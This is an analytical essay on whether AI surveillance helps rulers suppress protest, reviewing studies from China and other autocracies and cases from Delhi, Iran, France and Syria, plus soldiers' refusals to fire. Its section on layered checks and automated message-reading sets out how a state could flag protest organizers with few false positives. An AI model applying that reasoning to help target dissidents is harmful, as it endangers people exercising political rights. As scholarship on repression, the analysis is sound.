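Surveillance might also reduce a ruler's need to keep people content. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) reasons that rulers usually can't tell their determined opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied. They therefore spend money on services for everyone, which keeps the mildly dissatisfied from joining the determined opponents in protest. A ruler who can identify the determined opponents can arrest them instead, which is cheaper. The formal models of revolt similarly imply that a ruler needs to concede less when revolt is less likely to succeed.

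Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in phases. The first phase linked databases of residents to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and another 280 finished later.

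Xu compared changes in spending between counties with and without a finished surveillance system, using records from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. Public security spending grew 11.6% more in counties with a finished system. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare spending did not fall, but it grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than it would have otherwise, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more.

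The second phase added street cameras. The government chose 660 counties and city districts as pilots, in three waves that finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared the pilots with the rest of the country, using 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners. Most of the detainees had been arrested for organizing, speaking or spreading information. The pilot counties had about 0.1 more detentions a year than the others, compared with an average of 0.13, so Xu concluded that the number of political prisoners almost doubled.

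That is a large proportional increase from a small base. It amounts to roughly 60 extra recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties, although the database includes only cases that became known abroad. One would also expect small numbers if the police were picking out organizers.

The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on spending. Before the last wave of cameras, trends in detentions were almost identical in the pilot counties and the counties that never became pilots, and the result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing. The spending comparison covers only two years after the first phase. Xu identified the early prefectures from a list of those the ministry had commended for excellent work, so they may have had unusually ambitious police. Security spending also includes the cost of running the new systems, which isn't necessarily repression.

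Pilot counties also ended up with 2.4% fewer hospital beds, 4.7% less grain and 10.8% less of the crops used for cooking oil than they would have had without the pilot. Xu reads the lower harvests as a sign that local governments were investing less in agriculture. It seems at least as likely that pilot counties were losing farmland to construction faster, although Xu does adjust for land area and the size of local industry. The numbers of pupils and welfare centers did not change noticeably.

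By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. The data can't show whether surveillance had removed the opposition or had stopped finding it.

### Digital repression in other autocracies

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world between 2000 and 2017. It combines experts' ratings of six government practices, including monitoring and censoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet, into an index of digital repression. Because the study is a statistical comparison and not an experiment, it is weaker evidence about causes, but it shows whether the pattern might extend beyond China.

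The study compared each dictatorship with itself over time. When the index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest of 50 or more people in the following year fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. The number of protests fell by 6% to 10%. These effects are fairly small. Governments also often use several forms of repression at once. In Cambodia, for example, protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government began blocking websites and monitoring the internet, but it had also used brute force against the protesters.

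On average, torture and political killings became more common in these countries when the digital repression index rose, even after adjusting for the government's technical capacity and people's use of online media. The theory of preventive repression allows for violence to fall instead when a government stops people from mobilizing. Frantz and colleagues think the most likely reason for the increase is that digital tools help governments find the people they want to hurt. In Egypt, the government broke into dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and reportedly arrested at least 33 people as a result.

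According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, Anita Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age* argues that online surveillance lets security forces choose their targets more selectively, whereas internet shutdowns tend to accompany larger and more indiscriminate violence. A government that shuts down the internet also loses a source of information about its opponents.

Frantz and colleagues then asked whether digital repression kept dictatorships in power. Dictatorships that used more of it were less likely to collapse. Each additional unit on the index was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. Other statistical methods did not confirm this. When they compared each dictatorship with itself over time, an increase in digital repression had no detectable effect on its survival. The data included only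 41 collapses, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

Protest has become a greater threat to dictators. By their count, protests brought down 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, while the share that fell to coups dropped from about a third to 9%. These data don't clearly show that tools that reduce protest lengthened dictators' rule, although this trend might lead one to expect it. Much of the index also measures censorship and shutdowns, which need no AI, so it is weak evidence of what better identification of opponents would do.

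### Lasting effects of Stasi informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a figure that Frantz and colleagues cite. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied how this spying affected people after the regime fell. They could compare neighboring places on either side of internal administrative borders because the number of spies varied between regions, partly due to how the Stasi organized itself.

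Lichter and colleagues found that after German reunification, people in places that once had more Stasi spies trusted each other and public institutions less. These places also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reports that electoral turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

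Organizers have to rely on people they don't know well, so a loss of trust could make popular resistance harder long after the surveillance ends. The effect on turnout is small, however, and voting in a democracy takes much less trust than organizing against a dictatorship. Even this dense network of informers did not prevent the mass protests of 1989.

Cameras and software may not damage trust the way informants do, because nobody has to worry that a friend is reporting on them. In a later experiment in China, described in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu found that digital and in-person surveillance both discourage political participation. Xu used a national survey and a natural experiment based on a 2015 explosion in Tianjin to check that the results held outside the experiment. Xu expects that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much opposition because it is less intrusive.

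If Xu is right, anger at surveillance may not make up for the greater difficulty of resisting, because AI could make people less able to organize without making them much angrier. The misuse of health codes in Henan is a counterexample, but people there were angry because officials had used the system to stop them from traveling, and they might have put up with a system that only watched them.

### Why phones helped the government in Iraq and rebels in Africa

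According to research on civil war, rebels survive because they know more than the government about what happens in each village. Mobile phones change who can share this information and with whom, and two studies of their spread had opposite results.

*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) uses data on the expanding phone network and records of insurgent attacks in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to compare violence before and after new coverage arrived. More coverage led to less insurgent violence, both in whole districts and around individual phone towers.

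Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into roughly 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometers across, and compared those with and without phone coverage. Organized violence was more likely in squares with coverage. The result held when they followed places over time and when they used an instrumental variable to separate the effect of phones from other local differences.

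Mobile phones can help both governments and rebels. Villagers can report rebels without their neighbors seeing them walk to an army post, and the army can listen to rebels' calls. But rebels can also use phones to recruit, arrange attacks and warn each other about patrols. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the government can act on what it learns. In Iraq, a large, well-equipped American force was ready to use tips and intercepted calls. In much of rural Africa, callers might have had no capable police force or army to report to, while rebels could still use phones to coordinate.

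On this explanation, AI would help strong states more than weak ones. A government with plenty of police could act on a list of likely organizers. One that barely controls its countryside might gain less from the list than rebels gain from using AI to translate and plan. That would fit Dragu and Lupu's mixed result for technologies that help both sides.

The contrast may partly reflect how the two studies measured violence. The African study used records based largely on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack in a place with phones. Weidmann later compared news-based records with military ones in Afghanistan and found that phone coverage made the press more likely to report violence. The Iraqi study used military records, which avoid most of this problem, so the evidence that phones reduced violence in Iraq is firmer than the evidence that they increased it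 in Africa.

### Beliefs about turnout and the effect of fear

Surveillance can also change what people think will happen if they protest. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied beliefs about turnout in an experiment with about 1,200 university students in Hong Kong. Before a pro-democracy march in 2016, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Afterwards, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

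The students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer were going became more likely to. This is the opposite of Kuran's theory of revolution, in which people become more willing to protest when they expect a bigger crowd. Perhaps the students felt less needed in a large crowd.

This doesn't refute Kuran's theory, because the march was a legal annual event that carried little danger at the time, so students had little need for safety in numbers. People facing soldiers might care much more about the size of the crowd. But the result means that a government can't be sure of keeping people at home by persuading them that nobody else will come, since that message could bring out the most committed when a protest is safe.

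A related experiment suggests that stopping one protest might prevent others. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) indirectly paid randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend a protest. These students were more likely to attend a later one without payment, but only if enough people in their social network had also been paid to attend the first. If protesting is partly a habit that groups of friends acquire together, police who keep a few friends away from one march may also reduce turnout at the next. A study that measures unrest only in the current quarter would not detect this later effect.

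Fear can deter people from dissenting even when the actual risk has not changed. Young (2019), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, ran an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. A randomly chosen group did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, while the rest did a neutral one. The frightened group was much less willing to express dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in a real choice during the study. They also became more pessimistic about the risks and less willing to take them.

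So a surveillance system might suppress protest by frightening people, even if it rarely identifies anyone correctly. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that AI can't reliably identify unknown dissidents would matter less than it seems, at least until people noticed the system's mistakes. But Young measured reactions shortly after a deliberate attempt to cause fear. A camera that people walk past every day may frighten them very little, and Chen and Zhan's work suggests whatever effect it has will fade.

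### From local effects to a whole regime

Comparisons between places can miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose that news of facial recognition made people all over China equally afraid to protest. Comparing prefectures with more of the technology to those with less would then show no effect, even if the effect were large. The estimates in *AI-tocracy* include only the additional effect of having more of the technology locally. They could instead be too high if people who avoided protesting in a heavily watched city protested in a less watched one.

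Extrapolating from these results is also risky. Even if one standard deviation more facial recognition reduces weather-related unrest by a quarter, four might not eliminate it. The first cameras may deter the people who are easiest to deter, and the rest may be more determined or better at hiding. It is equally possible that surveillance does little until it covers nearly everyone, and then suddenly makes organizing impossible. The Chinese data come from intermediate levels of surveillance, so they aren't enough to determine which is right.

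If protest spreads in cascades, as Kuran theorized, a system that reduced local protest by a quarter might prevent a revolution or might have no effect on whether one occurred.

Most local incidents, such as disputes over wages or land, don't threaten the regime. They can even be useful to the central government, since Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that reports of local unrest help it monitor local officials. If local police used AI to suppress such incidents, the government might look more secure while learning less about growing grievances.

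A large local effect on protest did not determine the outcome of East Germany's 1953 uprising. Western Allied forces had briefly occupied part of the country in 1945 before handing it over to the Soviet Union. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) compares towns on either side of the line where the armies had met, and finds that those on the western side were about 15 percentage points more likely to have protests in 1953. That difference is 68% of the average rate, much larger than the effect of digital repression on the chance of protest that Frantz and colleagues found. But Soviet troops put down the uprising on both sides of the line.

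## Observed use of AI surveillance against protest

Statistical studies can estimate how much surveillance changes protest on average, but they show little about how police use it. The most useful recent case for understanding that is a student protest in Delhi in the summer of 2026. Reporters, rights groups and lawyers documented face-matching cameras there, and the police described the system to India's Supreme Court.

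### India's student protests

In May 2026, about 2.2 million people took India's medical school entrance exam for about 130,000 places. The authorities voided the results after discovering that the exam paper had probably leaked. At about the same time, the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes how the Cockroach Janta Party, which began as a joke mocking the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, became an outlet for students' anger. In June, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, to demand the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan.

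Inzamam and Kar, who covered the protests, saw AI-enabled cameras along the streets, drones overhead, and photographers working for the police in the crowd. A police van called Ikshana carried eight cameras and compared faces with police databases in real time. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* that police also put four face-matching units at key entrances and exits. Officers monitored the results live. If the system matched someone to a wanted suspect, the police unit responsible for the case got an alert and decided what to do.

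In August, the police told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site between July 20 and July 26, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said it did not build profiles of peaceful protesters who had no record. But the database covers people accused of serious offenses, so a "criminal record" here need not mean a conviction. The system also has to scan everyone's face to find the people in the database, so the assurance can only concern whose data the police keep. The 2,873 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many faces the system scanned and how many of its matches were wrong.

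On July 20, protesters tried to march to parliament. The authorities had refused permission, banned gatherings of more than five people, closed metro stations and shut down the internet in the area. Amnesty International's *India* (2026) draws on verified videos in which police beat protesters with batons and a riot-control officer fires a shotgun into the crowd. Euronews (2026) reports that police said they used force only after protesters turned violent. Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026) describes a video of protesters beating a policeman, but calls the protests largely peaceful. Police counted more than 400 injured people, including officers. Human police, not face matching, stopped the march, using barricades, batons and tear gas.

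The cameras were more useful afterward. Investigators used them to look for people who had attacked officers or damaged vehicles, and planned to check each identity against police records, according to The Pioneer's *AI cameras help police identify suspects in CJP protest violence* (2026). Within three days the police had opened ten cases. They had also detained nearly 100 people, according to The Pioneer's *Police register six FIRs, detain 100 in CJP protest crackdown*. The police also asked the public for information and promised to keep informants' names secret, so they evidently did not expect the cameras to identify everyone.

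Some evidence suggests that police stopped people on their way to the protests. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who attended regularly, told Inzamam and Kar that he had seen officers detain students at metro stations after recognizing them from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. If he is right, this was preventive repression. But this is one protester's account, and an officer with a photograph could recognize a bag without AI. JURIST's *India extends detention-without-charge powers in Delhi amid student protests* reports that an order in force until October 18 let police detain people for up to 12 months without charge.

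While the protest was still going on, Aishe Ghosh petitioned the Delhi High Court, alleging "continuous surveillance" of peaceful protesters. The police opposed the petition and said they were only maintaining law and order (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Only Ensuring Law & Order'*). The central government told the judges that police routinely film every protest (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*). On July 28 the judges suggested that Ghosh file a new petition (Prasad, 2026, *Jantar Mantar Protests*).

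A member of parliament, A. A. Rahim, also petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that no law authorized the scanning. He said the police had admitted that they had not assessed its effect on privacy, and had earlier described face recognition as a tool for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that the court agreed on August 13 to hear the case together with earlier ones. The petition's claims are one side's allegations. The litigation did make the police describe their use of face matching on the record, but too late to affect the summer's protest.

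The protest continued after the crackdown, and hundreds of people were still camping at Jantar Mantar the day after the march, according to Michigan Public's *India's youth-led Cockroach movement vows to continue protest after police crackdown* (2026). Telangana Today's *Delhi Metro closures around Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that nearby metro stations stayed shut for at least four days, so people walked to the site. On July 25 the party ended its protest because Pradhan had resigned, according to The News' *Indian activists demand release of detained 'cockroach' protesters* (2026). The party's spokesman said the government had promised not to punish protesters, but ThePrint reports that he soon complained of arrests in three states.

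A second round of protest in the autumn, calling for the chief election commissioner to resign over alleged irregularities in the voter rolls, went worse for the movement. Police detained the party's leaders, who promised on their release to continue, according to Arab News' *India’s ‘cockroach’ leaders vow to keep up election protests* (2026). Kumar (2026) writes in *What Happened To Cockroach Movement Suddenly?*, an article on an Indian film and politics website, that the campaign had died down by November 19. Kumar attributes this partly to the detentions, but also thinks the public cared less about the election commissioner than about other issues, such as a new gasoline blend.

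The leaders had been giving press conferences, so the police hardly needed AI to find them. The autumn campaign's failure, like the summer campaign's success, is therefore weak evidence about whether face recognition works. The police seem to think the technology is worth having. In October, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, 2026) reported that they were planning riot vans equipped with AI and a network of face-recognition cameras.

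### China and Russia

In Xinjiang, police use a predictive system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares it with five other systems, including some in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Across the six, the paper finds that police and other officials reused administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and that human oversight often failed because users did not comply with it. The paper also warns that the definition of a suspicious person can become vague enough to cover protesters or a whole ethnic minority.

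Open protest by Uyghurs in Xinjiang has become very rare. The authorities introduced AI surveillance there, but they also detained Uyghurs on an enormous scale. The case shows that a state can suppress a minority with AI and a great many officials, but it is unclear how much the AI contributed.

Police across China had more trouble with the White Paper protests of November 2022. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that the blank sheets let people express dissent without writing anything forbidden. There had been some public warning of the anger a month earlier, when banners on a Beijing bridge attacked the surveillance state and its "dictator." The surveillance system, which was designed to identify individuals, did not stop crowds from forming in several cities.

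The authorities tracked down some of the participants even as they abandoned the lockdowns. Identifying people, by whatever mix of cameras, phones and ordinary police work, did not save the policy, but it helped the authorities punish participants after the protest and perhaps deter the next one.

In 2019, cameras in the Moscow metro identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin, and police detained him. He had demonstrated alone, so police had to find only one person. Glukhin later won a case at the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia had by then stopped recognizing the court's authority. Some activists tried to confuse the cameras with face paint, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. Such cameras are probably most effective against small protests like Glukhin's, because police can detain one person, or ten, without worrying about a crowd's reaction.

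### France and Hong Kong

French protesters in the autumn of 2026 hardly tried to hide their plans. Organizers used a public online map where anyone could mark a roundabout, refinery or fuel depot. The movement began on September 21 outside a secondary school near Paris, over teacher shortages, decaying buildings and the algorithm that allocates university places. By October 1 it had affected 1,027 schools, and protesters had blockaded 222 of them. On October 17 the "yellow vests," a movement known for blocking roads, joined the students, and the Interior Ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches. These figures come from Mushro's opinion piece *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (2026).

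The government used algorithmic cameras to scan crowds for possible violent events, according to Mushro, and put spyware on organizers' phones. Scanning for violence is a different task from matching faces. Police can use it to decide where to send officers, but the officers still have to go there and clear the road. The police also didn't need AI to find information that was on a public map. The movement grew for nearly four weeks under this surveillance, and blockades were still going on in late October.

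Mushro compares France with Catalonia, where the independence group Tsunami Democràtic tried harder to keep its activities secret in 2019. New members could join its app only by scanning a code from an existing member. The app sorted them into small local groups and revealed the location of each action shortly before it began. Participants blocked a highway at the French border for 30 hours. Citizen Lab later found that spyware had targeted at least 65 people connected with the wider independence movement. Spain also investigated Tsunami for terrorism for nearly five years, until a procedural ruling ended the case in 2024. Careful organizers could therefore still surprise a well-equipped state, although they faced consequences afterward.

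In Hong Kong, protesters in 2019 used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to block or dazzle cameras. These methods helped individuals avoid recognition, and the protests went on for months. Large street protests ended in 2020, after covid restrictions made gathering illegal and a new national security law exposed organizers to long prison sentences. As in Delhi's autumn campaign, many of the people the authorities prosecuted were already well known. Face recognition does more to help a government control ordinary attendees, who are too numerous for the police to know by sight.

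### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot give rulers the control they hope for, because any system for predicting dissent needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the system flags many harmless people, including some who were loyal to the government until it punished them. If the threshold is high, the system misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control until people get angry and then loosening it.

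Because organizers are rare, even an accurate surveillance system can flag far more harmless people than organizers. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million people are organizing protests, and that a system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organizers and 99,990 harmless people, so only about 1% of the people on the police's list would be organizers.

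The government could set a stricter threshold for flagging people. If the system then flagged 60% of organizers and one in 10,000 harmless people, the list would shrink to about 1,600 people, 600 of them organizers. But the other 400 organizers would go undetected.

This arithmetic doesn't apply when police are only checking a face against a suspect's photograph, and it matters less for movements that operate in the open. The Cockroach Janta Party's founder spoke to reporters, and the French published a map. Such movements rely on their size for protection, so a government that knows who leads them still has to decide whether it can risk arresting them.

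### Better data and cheap follow-up

A government can reduce the error rates by checking each flag again with different information. A first system might look at people's contacts, for example, and a second might read their messages. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but this is true only if the error rates stay the same. The table shows what happens in the example if each later check also keeps the flag on 99% of the real organizers it checks.

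| Method | Organizers found | Harmless people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an organizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Three checks with unrelated errors | 970 | 10 | 99% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false positives | 980 | 49,995 | 2% |

With three good, independent checks, the police would miss 30 organizers out of 1,000 and wrongly suspect 10 people out of 10 million, so the dilemma nearly disappears. The last row shows why independence may be hard to achieve. Someone who runs a church choir or a football club also has many contacts, arranges meetings and messages groups, so several systems could mistake that person for a protest organizer for the same reason.

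The cost of checking is a weaker obstacle. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to become a bottleneck. If an analyst spent a full working day on each of the 100,980 people initially flagged, the job would take about 440 analysts one year. A country of that size would have about 150,000 spies if it had as many per person as East Germany did. Human review would be slow, but a determined state could afford it. AI that reads and summarizes a person's messages could do the same work much faster and for much less money, so the bottleneck may not last.

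Automated follow-up also reduces the resentment that false positives cause. People resent being wrongly flagged if the police turn up at their door, or if their health code turns red and they can't travel. If the only consequence is that software reads more of their messages, they will probably never know. A government could therefore set a low threshold for extra monitoring and a much higher one for arrest. It would still make mistakes when deciding whom to arrest, but would punish far fewer harmless people. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the argument of Anastasopoulos and Lian, who mostly assume that being flagged has visible consequences.

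Their other two reasons for expecting errors to persist are better. One is that people adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person. The other is that officials distort the data. Local officials may hide incidents to report stability or exaggerate threats to seem vigilant, and companies that sell the systems tend to overstate how reliable they are. Repeating the analysis with a better model would not correct a false report and could even make it more convincing.

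Some future organizers also can't be found in advance because they have not yet decided to organize anything. The Cockroach Janta Party was only two months old when it marched on parliament. In April, a system with access to every message could have found students worried about exams and jobs, but there were millions of them. It could not have predicted that a leaked exam and a judge's insult would turn a few of them into leaders. Once the movement began, AI might have detected it within days, which would be very useful to a government willing to make arrests at once.

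Rulers also don't always care about false positives. In Xinjiang, the people wrongly suspected belong mostly to a minority that cannot overthrow the government by itself, so their anger threatens the government relatively little. The calibration dilemma restrains a government when the people wrongly suspected are numerous, connected to officials and able to resist. If automated force or labor displacement took away their ability to resist, the government could tolerate many more errors. The dilemma therefore depends partly on popular resistance still working, so it can't by itself show that resistance will survive the other effects of AI.

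### Fear without accurate detection

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear of surveillance can keep people at home even when detection is poor. They call this the "panopticon bluff," after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave as if they are always watched because they never know when they are. They think the bluff is fragile, because people lose their fear when they see the system fail. Their examples are the misuse of health codes in Henan and the use of cameras to identify women without a hijab in Iran, where many women continued to go out uncovered.

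They also cite research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research is only loosely relevant, because ignoring an algorithm's advice is different from ignoring its power to get you arrested. An unreliable system may frighten people more, since it could flag them by mistake.

Whether fear deters protest depends on how much safer it is to stay at home. Suppose a protester has a 10% chance of arrest and someone who stays at home has a 1% chance. Protesting adds nine percentage points of risk. If the system is so inaccurate that the protester's chance is 6% and the other person's is 5%, protesting adds only one point. People might be more afraid overall, but they would have less reason to stay at home. Fear can therefore still deter protest when detection is moderately poor, but not when arrests are close to random.

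Tharien's experience in Delhi fits either view. He said he always felt watched, and that police at the stations made sure students saw them, but he kept going to protests anyway. However, reporters at a protest could not have interviewed any students who stayed home because of the cameras. The experiment with opposition supporters in Zimbabwe is better evidence that fear reduces dissent, at least briefly.

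### What would have happened without the cameras

A protest that continues under surveillance might have been much larger without it. Suppose that 50,000 people came to Jantar Mantar in July, but 70,000 would have come without surveillance. Surveillance then kept almost 30% of them away. Reporters would have seen the same crowd if only 50,000 had wanted to come and surveillance had deterred no one, and the minister might have resigned in either case.

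The Delhi police also combined face matching with a ban on gatherings, an internet shutdown, closed metro stations, tear gas and the threat of long detention. Some of these measures kept people away, while the violence may have brought others out. The summer and autumn campaigns can't serve as a before-and-after comparison either, because by autumn the party had already won its most popular demand and was pursuing a different one.

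Known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists write about surveillance at protests that take place, usually in countries where they can work and where lawyers can question the police in court. Documented cases therefore probably make surveillance look less effective at preventing protest than it is. Police statements have the opposite bias, since a force that has bought cameras has a reason to present every match as a success. Beraja and colleagues could estimate an effect in China only because they compared many places with different amounts of the technology.

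## Case histories of security forces and the prospect of automated force

Cameras can identify people in a crowd, but governments still need officers or soldiers to clear a street. In Delhi, officers with batons and tear gas stopped the march on parliament, and Iran's government survived in January 2026 because members of its security forces agreed to shoot. Rulers can't be sure beforehand that these forces will obey. Soldiers have relatives among the public, can stay at home or aim to miss, and have the weapons to overthrow the ruler themselves.

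### Forces that held back

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, which East Germany's parliament had endorsed. But some militiamen had failed to report for duty, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The official in charge telephoned Berlin, got no clear answer in time, and told the police to act only in self-defense. Soviet troops, who had crushed the 1953 uprising, stayed in their barracks. Nobody wanted to be responsible for ordering the police to shoot, and that was enough to prevent a massacre even though the police did not mutiny.

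In Tunisia, police killed many protesters in December 2010 and January 2011 without stopping the uprising. President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali had kept the army small, poorly funded and out of politics, so its officers had little to lose if he lost power. The army did not fight to save him, though the well-known story that its chief refused an order to shoot is doubtful. On January 14 the head of a police antiterrorism unit detained members of the ruling family at the airport without orders, and Ben Ali fled the same day.

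Egypt's army had its own businesses and received American aid. Crowds overwhelmed the police on January 28, 2011, and three days later the army announced that it would not use force against the people. Its conscripts came from the same families as the protesters, so an order to shoot would have been risky. Its generals could also expect to keep their privileges without President Hosni Mubarak, and they took power themselves when he resigned.

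In August 2013, after the army had removed an elected president, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day at Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya square. The army still consisted largely of conscripts, so conscription alone can't explain its restraint in 2011. By 2013 the generals were defending their own rule, and much of the public was on their side.

### Forces that fired

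When China's leaders declared martial law in May 1989 to end the Tiananmen protests, crowds blocked the troops' trucks and pleaded with the soldiers, who withdrew. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into Beijing and later went to prison. The leaders brought in units from across the country and told them that they were facing a counterrevolutionary rebellion. On the night of June 3 the troops shot their way into the city, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Despite Xu's refusal, the 38th Group Army took part under another commander.

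When protests began in Syria in 2011, most conscripts were Sunni Arabs, like most of the protesters. But Alawites, the religious minority to which President Bashar al-Assad belonged, dominated the officer corps and the elite units. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the following years, but mostly alone or in small groups. The government relied on its most loyal units for the worst of the repression. Alawite officers had reason to fear revenge if Assad lost, whether or not they had shot anyone. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah also sent the government help, as Russia did later.

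The same army fell apart in less than two weeks in late 2024. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and ordinary soldiers earned a few tens of dollars a month. Assad ordered a 50% pay raise on December 4, as rebels advanced, and fled on December 8. By then few soldiers thought he could win, so the raise was worth little to them.

Protests began in Iran on December 28, 2025, after the currency collapsed. UN News (2026) reported that UN investigators had credible accounts of orders for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint. The government cut off the internet and telephones on January 8. According to Amnesty International's *Right to Protest*, the massacres took place mainly on that day and the next. Police, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and its Basij militia took part, and some of them fired from the roofs of houses, mosques and police stations. The UK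 government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* notes that the crowds were much smaller by January 11 to 13.

The number of dead is still uncertain. The government announced 3,117 deaths. By February 15 the rights group HRANA had confirmed at least 7,015, including 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing 11,744 more. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention an estimate of more than thirty thousand, far above the confirmed count. In September the UN investigators concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces," according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

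*Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, found few credible signs of high-level defection. The army openly sided with the government, which it had never done during earlier street protests. OSW's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026) reports that the government kept its forces loyal by presenting the crackdown as a defense against foreign interference. American and Israeli politicians had openly supported the protests, which probably made that claim more believable. CIVICUS Lens' *Iran* points out that the Revolutionary Guard also had a direct stake in the government's survival because it runs an economic empire.

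Some hints suggest that the government was less sure of its forces than it seemed. It brought in up to 5,000 Shia militiamen from Iraq, according to OSW, and people linked to the regime moved large assets abroad. During the blackout, nobody outside Iran would have noticed a policeman who quietly went home. There is good evidence that no large part of the forces changed sides, but little evidence of how many individuals refused.

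### What makes a soldier refuse

These cases have no single cause in common, but a simple calculation can show how their causes fit together. Suppose a soldier thinks the government will fall with probability p. If he refuses to shoot and the government survives, it will punish him, at a cost of R. If he shoots and the government falls, its successor will punish him for the shooting, at a cost of F. He also dislikes shooting people, which is worth m to him. He does better by refusing when

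p > (R − m) ÷ (R + F).

The numbers below are illustrative, with R set at 10 throughout.

| Soldier's situation | F | m | Refuses if the chance of the government falling is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conscript | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| Has friends in the crowd | 10 | 6 | 20% |
| Thinks the crowd are foreign-backed terrorists | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Expects revenge even if he never shoots | 0 | 2 | 80% |

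The last row resembles the position of an Alawite officer in Syria. Refusing would have done little to protect him from the rebels, so he had reason to obey until the government was almost certain to fall. Higher pay also raises R, because a well-paid soldier loses more by refusing.

Each soldier's estimate of p depends on what he expects the other soldiers to do. If he sees a few units refuse orders, he may decide the government is more likely to fall and refuse as well. Defection can therefore spread in the kind of cascade Kuran described among protesters. This helps explain why an army can hold for thirteen years and then dissolve in less than two weeks. It may also be why rulers isolate soldiers from the news and bring in troops from far away.

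The governments of China and Iran crushed these revolts without AI to replace soldiers, and Assad's government held on for years without it. All three found enough people willing to shoot, often by choosing carefully among their forces. The chance that soldiers will refuse to shoot is therefore an unreliable protection for the public. It works best when the soldiers resemble the crowd, the commanders expect to do well without the ruler, and the ruler already looks weak.

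### How automation would weaken the restraint

Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would make security forces less able to threaten their ruler or refuse particular orders. An army that might overthrow the ruler can bargain for its own interests and, to some extent, for those of the people it comes from. Drones have no family ties to protesters and don't need to be paid. Even if officers kept their jobs, threatening to walk out would give them less leverage once machines could do most of their work.

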